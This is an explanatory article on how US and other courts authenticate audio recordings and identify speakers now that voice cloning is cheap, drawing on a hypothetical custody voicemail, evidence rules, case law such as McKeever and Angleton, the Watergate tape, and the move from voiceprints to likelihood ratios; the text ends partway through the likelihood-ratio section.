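# Authenticating Audio Evidence in Court in the Age of Cheap Voice Cloning

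## What a court must decide about a recording

Audio evidence is any sound recording that a party offers in a legal case, such as a wiretap, a police interview, an emergency call or a voicemail. American courts have admitted recordings for about seventy years. Before a judge or jury may rely on one, the party offering it (the proponent) must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the proponent says it is. For most of those seventy years, authentication was fairly simple. A witness explained who had kept the tape, someone who knew the speaker recognized the voice, and if the party resisting the recording (the opponent) alleged tampering, an expert looked for cuts. These kinds of proof all predate software that can cheaply imitate a particular person's voice from a short sample.

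### A voicemail in a custody dispute

In a hypothetical case, two separated parents are litigating custody of their child in a US state court. The mother offers a forty-second voicemail in which a man's voice threatens her. She says the father left it. She exported the message from her phone as an audio file and forwarded it to her lawyer through a messaging app, and the forwarded copy is the exhibit. The father denies that he made the call or spoke the words. Anyone can download online videos containing hours of his speech.

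Family-court judges already worry about this situation. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* reports that some have acknowledged that deepfakes (audio, images or video fabricated or altered with generative AI to look or sound real) have reached their courtrooms, and gives the example of a fake cellphone recording of a spouse. This does not mean the mother is lying. The father may have left the message and be relying on everyone's knowledge that fakes exist to cast doubt on it, an advantage called the liar's dividend. Or both parents may be telling the truth, and somebody else called her phone with an imitation of his voice.

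A judge must decide four things about a recording: whether it is genuine and unaltered, who is speaking, when the words were spoken, and how much weight it deserves. A court can easily mistake proof of one for proof of another. Suppose the father shouted those words during a quarrel with his brother three years ago, and someone played a recording of the quarrel into the phone. The voice would be his, but he would not have spoken the words on the date of the call. Or suppose a cousin who sounds like him made the call. The file would be unaltered and the date correct, but the speaker would not be the father.

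Cloned speech played down a telephone line is the most difficult case for the older methods because every record about the file is accurate. The voicemail system recorded a real call at the time shown, and nobody has altered the file since, but the father never spoke, even though the voice sounds like his. The recording's weight is a separate question from its authenticity. Even if the father said every word, the judge must still decide whether forty seconds, without what came before them, show a danger to the child or a single bad evening.

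### What the file contains

A microphone turns the pressure of sound waves into a varying voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at fixed intervals. Each measurement is called a sample. A compact disc holds 44,100 samples a second for each channel, and the traditional telephone network uses 8,000. A digital recording can't hold frequencies above half its sampling rate, so telephone speech stops below 4,000 hertz and loses much of the hiss that separates an "s" from an "f". At 8,000 samples a second and 16 bits a sample, the 40-second voicemail comes to 320,000 samples, or 640 kilobytes.

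Phones compress speech before sending it. The compression software, called a speech codec, cuts the signal into slices of about twenty milliseconds and keeps a compact description of each slice, which the receiving phone uses to rebuild something that sounds much the same. At 12.2 kilobits a second, the top rate of one widely used mobile codec, a 40-second voicemail shrinks to about 61 kilobytes, roughly a tenth of its original size, and the discarded detail cannot be recovered. The mobile network, the voicemail server, the phone's export function and the messaging app may each decode the message and compress it again, losing a little more detail and leaving new traces each time. An examiner looking for edits or synthetic speech has only the remaining signal to work with.

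An audio file usually carries metadata, such as its format, length and creation date, and sometimes the name of the device or program that wrote it. Metadata can help show where a file came from, but anyone can rewrite it with free software, and messaging apps commonly drop or replace it. Even an innocent export can put the export date where a reader expects the date of the call.

A hash is a short number that a program computes from the whole content of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash whatever the size of the file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. Matching hashes therefore show that two files are identical, but not how the first file was made or what happened to it before someone computed its hash. Harmless changes also alter the hash. If the messaging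 app compressed the mother's file again, the lawyer's copy will sound like the message on the phone but have a different hash, and that mismatch is not a sign of forgery.

### What a voice clone is

A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person. It is usually made with a text-to-speech model trained on recordings of many speakers. The user provides a sample of the target's speech and types the words, and the model generates a recording of those words in that voice. A related technique, voice conversion, uses a sample of the target's speech to replace the voice in the user's own spoken performance, keeping its timing and emotion. After a decade of rapid improvement, current systems can work from a few seconds of clear speech, so the father's online videos are far more than enough. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers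 that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence, takes it as given that any member of the public can now make a deepfake with little effort or expense.

### The threshold for letting a recording in

The Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, govern trials in US federal courts. The current text, in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), has no separate test for audio. Under the sufficiency standard in Rule 901(a), a party who offers an item of any kind must produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what that party says it is. State courts hear custody disputes, but many states have copied the federal wording, and the Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 901. Authenticating or Identifying Evidence* repeats it word for word.

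The standard is low because the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury, hearing the supporting evidence, could find the voicemail genuine, not whether it is genuine. A judge who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the father spoke those words should still admit the recording if a reasonable juror who believed the mother could conclude that he did.

Rule 901(b) gives a non-exhaustive list of examples of adequate proof. A witness with knowledge can testify that the item is what it appears to be. Distinctive contents, taken together with the circumstances, can also be enough, as when a caller mentions something that only a few people know. An opinion about a voice is enough if the witness has heard that voice at any time in circumstances that connect it with the alleged speaker. If the mother, who lived with the father for years, testifies that the voice is his, she has ordinarily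 met the standard. The jury can consider his denial in deciding whether to believe her, but the denial is not a reason for the judge to exclude the recording.

Scholars disagree about which facts the proponent must support. Most courts and commentators have read Rule 901 as requiring support for every fact that the item's relevance depends on. Johnson (2025) argues that the words "what the proponent claims it is" should be read literally, so that the proponent must support only the claims she actually makes about the item. On that reading, the mother could authenticate the file as "a message I received" without mentioning the father. That would gain her little, because the threat matters to custody only if he made it, and Rule 104(b) separately requires enough evidence to support a finding on any fact that relevance depends on. The speaker's identity also matters under the hearsay rule, which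 allows the words to be used against the father as a party's own statements provided that he said them.

Under Rule 1003, a duplicate, even a copy of a copy, is as admissible as the original unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or the circumstances make it unfair to use the copy. In 2026 the Iowa Supreme Court applied its state's version of this rule to a copied video whose source device police had never recovered. Brown (2026) reports in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that the defense lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video, and that the justices held the video was properly before the jury.

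Canadian judges ask much the same question. Under section 31.1 of the Canada Evidence Act, a party who offers an electronic document must show that it is what it purports to be. *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* (Merminod, Dingle and Nickerson, 2026) describes this as an undemanding test, after which the judge or jury must still assess reliability and weight. Provincial statutes follow similar principles in civil cases. The Canadian Judicial Council has since published guidance for judges on AI and digital evidence, but the guidance makes no new law. According to the defense lawyer Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the tools in it are familiar ones, including cross-examination and the chain of custody (the record of who held an item and what they did to it).

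### Where the judge has to be persuaded

The threshold is higher for most other disputes over admissibility. Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides preliminary questions, such as whether a witness is qualified or a privilege applies, and may consider material that the jury could never see. She must find the necessary facts by a preponderance of the evidence, which means she herself must think them more likely than not. The judge in the voicemail case, who puts the chance that the recording is authentic at one in three, would have to exclude it under this standard.

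The preponderance standard used under Rule 104(a) comes from a 1987 Supreme Court decision, *Bourjaily v. United States*, rather than the rule's text, and some judges and lawyers have overlooked it. The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) would add it to the rule. Public comment on the draft is open until February 15, 2027, and the change could not take effect before December 2028. It would not change the standard for authentication, because the new sentence applies only where the rules do not provide otherwise, and the explanatory note lists Rule 901 among the situations that require a lower standard. A special rule that would apply the preponderance standard to suspected deepfakes exists only as a working draft.

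Expert testimony does fall under the preponderance standard. Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment added the phrase "more likely than not". The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules explains that many courts had been leaving these requirements for the jury to weigh, although the judge must enforce them before the jury hears the testimony.

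Together, the two standards make it easier to admit the voicemail than to challenge it with expert testimony. The mother can get the recording in with her own opinion that the voice is the father's. If the father wants an expert to testify that the voice is synthetic, he must, as the proponent of that testimony, persuade the judge that the expert's method is reliable. The mother must do the same if she calls an expert to say that the voice matches. So evidence from a method that is good enough to guide an investigation may still never reach a jury. Lawyers often argue about the method's known error rate, or its lack of one.

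### Judge and jury

Once a recording is in evidence, the jury decides whether it is genuine and what it proves. Rule 104(e) preserves each side's right to give the jurors evidence about weight and credibility, so the father can testify that he never called, produce his phone bill and challenge the mother's account of the export. North Carolina's appeals court treated phone records the same way in *State v. Crawley* (2011), a case in the UNC School of Government's collection. It held that identification by a phone company employee and a detective was enough to admit the records, and that any question about their accuracy was for the jury.

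The Judicial Conference of the United States reasons that jurors can be trusted to decide some questions, including authentication, because they are in as good a position as the judge to find the contested fact and there is little or no risk that they will be misled.

Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to sort twenty-eight images, videos, audio clips and text passages into authentic and AI-generated. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) carries their abstract. On audio the participants did no better than chance, and they mistook synthetic clips for genuine ones more often than the reverse. Legal training gave no advantage, and participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Only some of the items were audio, and real jurors also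 hear witnesses and learn where a recording came from, so the result applies to listening alone and not to whole trials. It supports only half of the Judicial Conference's reasoning. Jurors may well be in as good a position as the judge, since neither can reliably detect a fake by listening, but the risk that a fake recording will mislead them does not look small. A higher standard would not help much if the judge applied it by listening, but it would help to the extent that it made the proponent bring other kinds of evidence.

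In most US states a judge decides custody without a jury, so the same judge rules on whether to admit the voicemail and later weighs it. The sufficiency standard screens out very little, and a judge with doubts can admit the recording and give it almost no weight. In the parents' case, the argument over admission is therefore likely to be short, and any money and expert time the parents can afford will go toward arguing how much weight the recording deserves.

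## Tape recordings and the chain of custody, from 1958

Before the Federal Rules of Evidence took effect in 1975, American judges decided case by case what a party had to prove about a recording. The proof usually came from the police officer who had run the machine. In *Monroe v. United States* (1956), an appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a lieutenant had given enough proof by describing the recorder, how he operated it, how accurate the recording was and who was speaking.

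The list that later courts adopted came from a less typical case, in which a defendant supplied the tape. Thomas McKeever and Lawrence Morrison, agents of a longshoremen's union, stood trial in New York for extorting money from a packing company. After the indictment, McKeever kept talking to Jack and George Ball, the brothers who ran the company, and he or people acting for him taped at least two of the conversations. When George Ball testified for the prosecution, the defense wanted to play a tape to the jury to show that Ball had earlier told a different story. Ball listened to it through earphones. He remembered the conversation and recognized McKeever's voice, and his brother's in the background, but not his own. He also could not say whether the tape held the whole conversation.

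In the Southern District of New York's *United States v. McKeever* (1958), Judge Herlands refused to let the jury hear the tape until the defense had shown, at a hearing without the jury, how it was made and whether it was accurate. Lawyers can question a witness about what he heard, but a recording "cannot be cross-examined", so the judge had to look into its accuracy first. Drawing on earlier decisions, he listed seven things that the party offering a recording must show:

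1. The device could record the conversation. A faulty or badly placed machine might miss words or distort them.
2. The operator knew how to use it. An incompetent one could record over a passage without noticing.
3. The recording is authentic and correct. This is the general question of whether the conversation took place and the tape reproduces it accurately.
4. Nobody has changed, added or deleted anything. Anyone with a razor blade and adhesive tape could cut a "not" out of a sentence.
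5. The party can show how it preserved the recording. This is the chain of custody, and it covers the periods when someone might have swapped or edited the tape.
6. Someone has identified the speakers.
7. The speakers talked voluntarily and in good faith, without inducement. This guards against words that somebody forced or baited out of a person, and it has nothing to do with the tape's accuracy.

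Herlands expected recordings to become common evidence and wanted courts to use them, with this preliminary proof as the safeguard against fraud. He did not ask for expert testimony or a technical explanation.

In *United States of America v. Thomas McKeever and Lawrence Morrison* (1959), the Second Circuit overturned the convictions because the trial judge had withheld grand jury testimony from the defense. It approved his refusal to play the tape of Jack Ball, which McKeever had made with a small recorder hidden under his coat. The tape was full of McKeever's own self-serving remarks, and he never testified, so he could not be questioned about them. The trial judge's list of requirements for admitting recordings survived the reversal. According to Acoustics Today (2015), forensic acousticians now know it as the Seven Tenets of Audio Authenticity.

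### How appeals courts loosened the list

Other appeals courts considered the list in more ordinary cases, where the police had made the tape. In *United States v. Harold McMillan*, decided by the Eighth Circuit in 1974, a federal narcotics agent had attached a recorder to an informant's telephone in Minneapolis and taped her arranging to buy heroin. The court approved the seven requirements and found that the agent had met them. He had heard the informant's voice throughout the recording, and he replayed the tape in her presence right after the calls. It was less clear how he knew the other voice was McMillan's, but the court accepted the identification because the events arranged on the calls then took place.

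Three years later, in *United States v. Biggins* (1977), the Fifth Circuit neither adopted nor rejected the list as a whole. It asked prosecutors to show that the operator was competent, that the equipment recorded accurately, that the relevant parts had not been materially changed, and who the speakers were. The court placed the burden on the government because the government knows how it made the tape, while a defendant may hear it for the first time in court. It also warned that sound recordings can be altered in ways nobody can detect.

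The government's proof in that case was poor. An agent in an apartment across the street had recorded a heroin sale, but he said nothing about his training and had not checked the tape against the conversation. Someone he did not know had copied the tape and filtered out noise, and nobody testified that the recording was unaltered. The court said these defects might be fatal in other circumstances, but it upheld the conviction because the informant and the undercover agent who were in the room described the conversation as it appeared on the tape. The Justice Department has since described the four elements in a brief as the preferred foundation for a tape, not a strict requirement. The Tenth Circuit (1998) again rejected "inflexible criteria" in a case where FBI agents had found the tape in a motor home and the government could not date the conversation exactly.

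The Eighth Circuit, which had adopted all seven requirements, now treats them as guidelines. Its most recent decision, *United States of America v. Bailey Belt* (2026), divided the judges over a private recording. A mother and son appealed their convictions for murdering a man outside a house in South Dakota. A neighbor's home camera had recorded shouting and part of the assault. An FBI agent downloaded the clips that day from an app on the neighbor's phone, but the neighbor died before trial, and nobody could explain the gaps between the clips, some longer than twenty minutes. The defense suggested that the neighbor had deleted footage to protect her niece, whom the defense accused of the killing.

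Two of the three judges held that the prosecution had cleared what they called a "low bar". Witnesses described the dark sedan, the fire and the police officer's arrival shown in the clips, and two witnesses recognized voices. The government did not have to rule out every possibility of tampering, and the jury could decide how much the gaps mattered. Judge Kelly dissented, pointing out that the agent did not know the name of the app or the make of the camera, and that no witness could say whether the camera ran continuously or whether a user could delete clips. The neighbor was also related to everyone present except the defendants. Kelly argued that a recording made automatically, by a device outside police control, needs at least one witness who can explain how the device works, though she did not want a return to rigid rules.

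In *McMillan*, *Biggins* and *Belt*, evidence from outside the recording made up for weak proof about the machine or its handling. A delivery followed the call, people in the room gave the same account, or a fire burned where the camera showed it. The mother's voicemail has much less outside support, because only she and the caller were on the line and the father says he was not there.

### The English approach

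English judges reached a similar position without a numbered list. In 1965 the court in *Regina v Maqsud Ali* saw no difference in principle between a tape recording and a photograph, which English courts had long admitted on proof that the prints came from untouched negatives. In 1972 the Central Criminal Court in London considered how strong that proof had to be for a tape. According to ICLR's *R v Robson* (1972), the disputed points were whether a prima facie case of authenticity was enough, and whether the jury had to be sure that a recording was genuine before considering its contents. Mr Justice Shaw ruled that a prima facie case was enough for admission. The prosecution had to give evidence of the recording's history up to its production in court, and the jury could hear the tape if that evidence, taken at face value, supported the claim that the tape was the original. This test is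 close to the American sufficiency standard, and Shaw gave a similar reason for it, that a judge who demanded more would be deciding the jury's question.

A case from Gibraltar, whose courts follow the English tradition, is closer to the voicemail. In *R. v. I. Marrache, B. Marrache, S. Marrache and Turnbull* (2013), heard in the territory's Supreme Court, the prosecution wanted to use covert recordings of a family quarrel in which two brothers accused of fraud appeared to admit mortgaging their sister's property without her consent. A barrister had given the police three compact discs, and a third brother, also a defendant, had apparently posted the police a digital recorder containing the same files. No witness testified to making the recordings. An expert was asked to check them for alterations but made no finding, apparently because a full investigation would have cost too much. There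 was also no evidence that the recorder had made the original recording.

The judge admitted the recordings. The speakers addressed each other by name, the conversation sounded natural and had no obvious breaks, and bank and company records confirmed the mortgage. In early January 2010, one of the brothers had also sent instructions to change his sister's name in the property records from "Rebecca Miller" to "Rebecca Marrache", which matched a complaint she made on the recording. Those instructions would be just as strong evidence today, because a forger can't easily make a target act on a conversation that never happened. The natural sound and the use of names would count for much less, since anyone can now script a conversation between cloned voices.

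### The gap in the Watergate tape

If nobody will say who handled a tape, an examiner can look for physical traces of what happened to it. The best-known attempt began in November 1973, during the investigation of President Richard Nixon's secret White House recordings. *President Richard Nixon's Daily Diary* (1972) lists a meeting between Nixon and his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, from 11:26 a.m. to 12:45 p.m. on June 20, 1972, three days after the Watergate break-in. The tape of that meeting contained only a buzz for 18½ minutes. According to the Audio Engineering Society's page *"Watergate" and Forensic Audio Engineering*, a federal court assigned six experts to verify the tapes, including finding out how the erasure had happened and whether anyone could recover the speech.

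The experts looked for splices and found none. They analyzed the buzz with oscilloscopes and computers, and they "developed" the tape by rubbing it with a fluid whose magnetic particles settled along the magnetic traces and made them visible. According to Time's contemporary report, *A Telltale Tape Deepens Nixon's Dilemma*, the suspected machine, a Uher 5000, had an erase head and a record head fixed 28.6 millimeters apart. When a recording was stopped with a key, the erase head left a tiny four-line mark. Releasing the machine's foot pedal stopped the tape without leaving that mark.

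The experts found five of these "off" marks in the buzz, each following an "on" mark, so someone had started and stopped the recorder by hand at least five times. Four other "on" marks had no matching "off" mark. A recorder must be stopped before it can be started again, so the experts suspected that overlapping erasures had wiped out the missing marks. But they had not observed those four endings, so they wrote "at least five, and perhaps as many as nine" segments.

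This finding ruled out the White House's explanation. Nixon's secretary, Rose Mary Woods, had testified that she pressed the record button by mistake while reaching for a telephone and must have kept her foot on the pedal through a call of about five minutes. She might have done so, but one such accident could not have produced five separate erasures. The White House had also suggested that her lamp and typewriter caused the buzz, but Time reported that the experts could not reproduce the sound with either one. They did reproduce it with her recorder, in which a defective part let hum from the power line onto the tape. After they replaced the part, the sound no longer matched.

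The panel's report to Judge John Sirica, dated January 15, 1974, concluded that this Uher had "probably" made the whole buzz. It also concluded that the tape had probably held speech there, because the experts found speech-like fragments, each shorter than a second, at three points that the erase head had missed. No method they knew could recover the words, and they could not tell from the marks on the tape who had pressed the keys, or why. The National Archives later had five individuals and companies try to recover speech from test tapes recorded on one of Nixon's machines and erased on Woods's Uher, and in 2003 decided not to go further. Los Angeles Times' *Nixon testimony sheds little light on missing tape mystery* reported that Woods had once seen Nixon pushing the buttons back and forth, and that his later chief of staff, Alexander Haig, also thought Nixon might be responsible, but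 neither account settled the matter.

The panel's report became the textbook for examining tapes in criminal and civil cases, and AES credits it with the principle that the results of different methods must agree. The physical methods depended on magnetic tape, however. Deleting a sentence from a digital file leaves no erase-head mark, and a perfect copy of the edited file is indistinguishable from the original edit.

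### Hashes, logs and certificates

Audio laboratories were already in the habit of sealing original tapes and working from copies. With digital recordings, examiners try to document exactly what a file contains when they collect it. An examiner connects the digital recorder or memory card through a write blocker, which lets a computer read the storage but not change it. She copies the contents, computes a hash of the copy, and logs the hash with the time, the device's serial number and her name. Everyone who later handles the copy signs the log too. Before trial, anyone with the copy can recompute the hash to check whether the copy has changed. A match is only as reliable as the logged hash, because someone who can change both the file and the log can make them agree. Phones are harder to copy this way because they usually have to be running, and their software keeps changing data. Examiners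 therefore disconnect them from networks and record each step.

The main American guidance comes from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a body of practitioners whose recommendations do not bind courts. *Best Practices for Forensic Audio* (2022) covers the handling and examination of audio evidence. SWGDE expects laboratories' audio procedures to follow such practices, and requires their technicians to understand audio technology and have their hearing checked regularly. It defines authentication as substantiating that the asserted origin of data is true, which is broader than matching hashes. If the mother says that the father left the message, authentication concerns the call as well as the file.

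Since December 2017, a party in federal court has been able to prove much of this with written certificates. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify that a record came from an electronic process that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) lets such a person certify that a copy matches the original data, normally by comparing hashes. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* gives the contents of a website and a security system's entry records as examples for the first rule, and a copy of a phone or hard drive for the second. The party must give the other side written notice and a chance to inspect the certificate and the exhibit. If nobody objects in time, no witness has to appear.

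*How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* (2016), a *Judicature* article, uses the example of a bank robbery in which one technician copies a suspect's phone in San Diego and another examines the copy in Atlanta. Previously the government would have had to call both technicians to testify, but with a certificate from the first, it needs to call only the second. In the South Dakota case, a certificate from someone who understood the neighbor's camera system could have answered many of Judge Kelly's questions.

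According to the article, a certificate can show that a messaging service accurately stored certain words sent between two accounts at a certain time, but not that a particular person wrote them. In *United States v. Browne*, a prosecution over Facebook chats with minors, the government had to connect the defendant to an account in the name "Billy Button". It did so with his statement to the police, the victims' testimony and a phone investigators found at his home.

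### When the voice itself is false

If somebody left the mother's voicemail by playing cloned speech down the telephone line, the recording could still meet six of the seven requirements from 1958. The voicemail system was able to record the call and needed no operator. Nobody has edited the message, and its custody record is complete if an examiner copied and hashed the phone the next morning. The mother knows the father's voice and identifies the speaker as him. Nobody induced the caller to speak. Only the third requirement, that the recording be authentic and correct, could exclude the clone, and it merely restates the question the judge has to decide.

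For decades this weakness caused courts little trouble. A forger needed a skilled mimic, or enough genuine tape to assemble the right words, and splicing might leave cuts that an expert could find. An unedited recording in the right voice had usually come from the right person, so it was reasonable to rely on a witness's word for whatever happened before collection. Voice cloning removes the reason for that trust. Custody evidence can still show that a file has not changed since somebody collected it, but not whether the recording was already a clone at that point.

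A police wiretap has much less of this problem because the chain of custody begins before the call. Agents choose the line, install the equipment and can listen live. Federal law then requires them to bring the recordings to a judge for sealing as soon as the wiretap order expires. Outsiders therefore have little opportunity to insert a fabricated file. Agents could still record a caller using a cloned voice, but the voice would have to keep up a live conversation. Calls in a criminal investigation also tend to lead to events that agents can watch, like the heroin deliveries in Minneapolis.

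In the voicemail case, the party who wants to use the recording also supplies it. On the mother's evidence so far, the documented chain of custody starts when her lawyer receives the forwarded file. An examiner could hash that file and issue a proper Rule 902(14) certificate, but the certificate would prove nothing about the export from her phone or whether there was ever a call. A recorder that signed each file as it captured it would start the chain earlier, but ordinary voicemail systems don't do that.

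The mother's lawyer can reply that other people's records extend the chain backwards. The handset may still hold the original message, with its time and the calling number. The mother's carrier may have a copy on its server, which an examiner can compare with the one on the handset. It will also have a record of an incoming call, and the father's carrier will have one if his phone made the call. Neither company has a stake in the custody dispute, and an employee of each can certify its records under Rule 902(13). If all of these records agree, the father can no longer plausibly say that she generated the file on a laptop, because a real call of the right length reached her phone at the right time.

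The mother's handset and the carrier records only partly answer the theory that someone played a clone of the father's voice over the phone. Callers can fake the number that appears on the recipient's screen, so the handset alone proves little about who called. The father's carrier records are better evidence. If they show that his phone called hers at that minute, then either he made the call or somebody else was using his phone, and he can be asked who. If they show no such call, the mother needs another explanation, such as a borrowed phone.

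Carriers delete old voicemails, sometimes within weeks, and federal privacy law restricts them from sharing a message's contents with private litigants, although the recipient can consent. A lawyer who wants the server copy therefore has to ask for it early, probably before knowing whether the father will claim the voice is fake.

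## Identifying the speaker, from voiceprints to likelihood ratios

The 1958 list required a party to identify the speakers on a recording, and the easiest way is to call a witness who knows the voice. Under Rule 901(b)(5), the witness needs no training and may have heard the voice in person, over a telephone or on another recording. The Tenth Circuit repeated in 2007 that a witness needs only "minimal familiarity" with the voice, and that the jury assesses any dispute about how well the witness knows it.

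In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Ortiz* (2015), a probation officer identified a defendant on wiretapped calls that were mostly in Spanish. The officer spoke no Spanish and had heard the man speak only English, but the court found the officer's familiarity with his voice well above the minimum required. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Carlos Mendiola* (2013), a linguist working for the Drug Enforcement Administration learned the defendant's voice from recordings of his prison calls, then told the jury that it was likely the voice on wiretapped calls about a cocaine deal. A federal court in Pennsylvania, in an opinion published by FindLaw, held that a witness need not have known the voice before hearing the disputed recording. The Fifth Circuit has repeatedly let prosecutors use circumstantial evidence to prove who was speaking, even when no witness recognized the voice.

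The rule for handwriting is stricter than the rule for voices. Rule 901(b)(2), as printed in Open Casebook's *Authentication by Experience or Observation*, does not let a lay witness rely on familiarity gained for the lawsuit. The drafters of the voice rule compared recognizing a voice to recognizing a person by sight, which doesn't take an expert. The voice rule's low bar also fits the sufficiency standard, since the opponent can ask the witness in front of the jury how often she has heard the speaker.

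The same rule applies to voicemails. In *Gonzales v. People* (2020), the Colorado Supreme Court allowed into evidence a voicemail left for a woman who was later murdered, based on one witness's identification of the defendant's voice along with testimony from a detective and the victim's sister-in-law.

Such opinions may not deserve much weight. Morrison and Thompson (2017), in *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony*, point out that lay recognition varies widely with the listener and the recording, and that people overrate their own ability. Recognition is most reliable when the listener has known the speaker for a long time. The mother would probably notice if a cousin were imitating the father, but a good clone would sound like him even to her.

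### The voiceprint

Experts tried to improve on listening by comparing pictures of speech called spectrograms. A spectrogram shows time along the bottom and frequency up the side, with more intense sound drawn darker. The machine of the 1960s held paper on a rotating drum and replayed a few seconds of speech once per turn. On each turn, a filter passed one band of frequencies, and a stylus drew that band as a line of varying darkness just above the last one. Vowels appear as dark horizontal bars at the formants, the resonant frequencies of the speaker's throat and mouth. An examiner compared spectrograms of the same word from the disputed recording and from the suspect, looking for matching shapes.

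*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces voiceprint identification to a classified report that two researchers at Bell Telephone Laboratories wrote in 1944 on identifying enemy radio speakers. They warned that one person's speech changes with emotion, microphone and occasion, and proposed collecting data on how common each vocal feature was, because a shared feature means little if half the population has it. Lawrence Kersta, also at Bell, dropped most of those cautions when he published the method in 1962. He compared ten common words by eye and reported 99.65% correct identifications. His tests were closed, meaning the examiner knew the right speaker was among the candidates and only had to pick the closest match.

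Kersta then testified at the California trial of Edward Lee King that voiceprints were comparable in accuracy to fingerprints. Seven scientists testified against Kersta, including the phonetician Peter Ladefoged, who warned that the court was being asked to accept something like palmistry. Kersta conceded that his process was an art and his opinion entirely subjective, and in 1968 the appeals court reversed King's conviction.

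### The Michigan experiment

The strongest evidence for voiceprints came from a study that the Michigan police commissioned with a federal grant. The sponsors were hardly neutral, since the study's stated goals included validating Kersta's method, but its design was far more demanding than his. Michigan State Police's *Voice Identification Research* describes how Oscar Tosi's team at Michigan State University recorded 250 male students, drawn at random from about 25,000, speaking a set of common words in isolation, in a fixed sentence and in varying sentences. Twenty-nine people with about a month's training then made 34,992 comparisons by eye, without hearing the voices. They spent about fifteen minutes on each comparison and had to reach a decision every time.

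In the easiest trials, which copied Kersta's, the examiners were wrong 0.51% of the time. Tosi's team also ran trials closer to police work, in which the speaker might not be among the candidates, the two recordings came from different sessions, and the words were part of sentences. In these trials, the examiners named the wrong person 5 to 6% of the time and missed a true match 10 to 12% of the time. (The 1972 journal article gives 6% and 13%.) They marked about 60% of their wrong answers as uncertain. Tosi therefore estimated that examiners allowed to give no opinion would make about 2% false identifications and 5% false eliminations, while deciding 74% of comparisons.

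Tosi argued that working examiners would do better still, since they could listen to the voices, take as long as they liked and ask for more samples. Other speech scientists replied that real callers shout, disguise their voices and speak spontaneously, none of which the students had done. Spontaneous speech mattered a great deal. In 1973, Barry Hazen found that examiners had an error rate of about 12% when both speakers said a word in the same context, and 52 to 57% when the contexts differed.

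Results from casework could not settle the argument, because nobody knew the right answers. The Michigan police examined 673 voices, identified 105, eliminated 172 and gave no opinion on 396. They reported thirty confessions or admissions that agreed with their examiners, and no proof that they had ever named the wrong person. But an innocent person wrongly named could seldom have proved it. The FBI's 1986 survey of 2,000 comparisons has the same weakness. It reported error rates below 1%, after examiners had declined to give a decision in about two-thirds of the cases.

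### From the 1979 report to exclusion

The FBI had asked the National Academy of Sciences in 1976 to study voiceprint identification. Eight specialists in speech, acoustics, engineering and law published *On the Theory and Practice of Voice Identification* in 1979. The method assumes that speech varies less from occasion to occasion in one person than it does between people, and the committee found that neither theory nor data adequately supported this. Koenig, an FBI agent who summarized the findings for the bureau's *Law Enforcement Bulletin*, quotes the committee's conclusion that existing error rates covered "only a few of the many combinations of conditions" found in real cases. The committee took no position on admissibility but recommended that any court admitting the evidence have its limits explained to the jury. The FBI used voice identification only to guide investigations and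 would not testify about it.

Many judges went on admitting voice comparison testimony. Morrison and Thompson counted 22 published rulings from 1967 to 1999 that admitted it and 15 that excluded it. In an old manual, *Admissibility Of Spectrograms (Voice Prints)*, the U.S. Department of Justice told prosecutors that most courts favored admission. Federal courts had long judged scientific evidence by whether scientists in the field generally accepted the method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to assess a method's reliability themselves, considering whether it had been tested, whether the results had been peer reviewed and published, its error rate, the standards governing its use, and whether scientists accepted it.

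*United States v. Angleton*, decided in 2003 by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, ended the use of voiceprints in federal court. The defendant, Robert Angleton, wanted an expert, Stephen Cain, to testify that Angleton was probably not the man on a tape that police had seized from his brother. Cain had listened to the tape and compared its spectrograms with those of a recording of Angleton reading the same phrases. He called the result a "possible elimination" in 1998 and a "probable elimination" in 2003. A second analyst found most of the phrases too poor in quality to compare.

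The government's witness was Hirotaka Nakasone, an FBI scientist who had trained under Tosi. Nakasone had defended voiceprints in a 1988 publication and in court the next year, but he now told the judge that the research had not supported them. Judge Rosenthal found that the error rate was unknown and that the method had not persuaded the scientific community. She also faulted Cain's work, because Angleton's sample sounded like a man reading aloud and the disputed tape had an echo that the sample lacked. She excluded the testimony. As of 2017, Morrison and Thompson knew of no reported case since then in which spectrographic evidence had survived a *Daubert* challenge.

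The term "voiceprint" remains in use even though the method has been abandoned. Yang and colleagues note that a federal identity-fraud statute still lists a "voice print" as unique biometric data, and some police laboratories in India and Japan still describe their work in similar terms.

### The likelihood ratio

Forensic voice comparison replaced the voiceprint. Some practitioners compare voices by ear, some measure pitch and formants, and some use automatic systems, which work in four steps.

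The software first cuts the speech into overlapping slices of about twenty milliseconds, starting a new one every ten, and describes the spectrum of each slice with a short set of numbers, typically about fourteen. The forty-second voicemail would yield some 4,000 sets. Next, a neural network that its makers have trained to tell thousands of speakers apart condenses all of them into one list of a few hundred numbers, called an embedding. The software does the same with a recording that is undoubtedly the father's. It then computes a score for how close the two embeddings are. In the last step a statistical model converts the score into a likelihood ratio:

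LR = P(evidence | same speaker) / P(evidence | different speaker)

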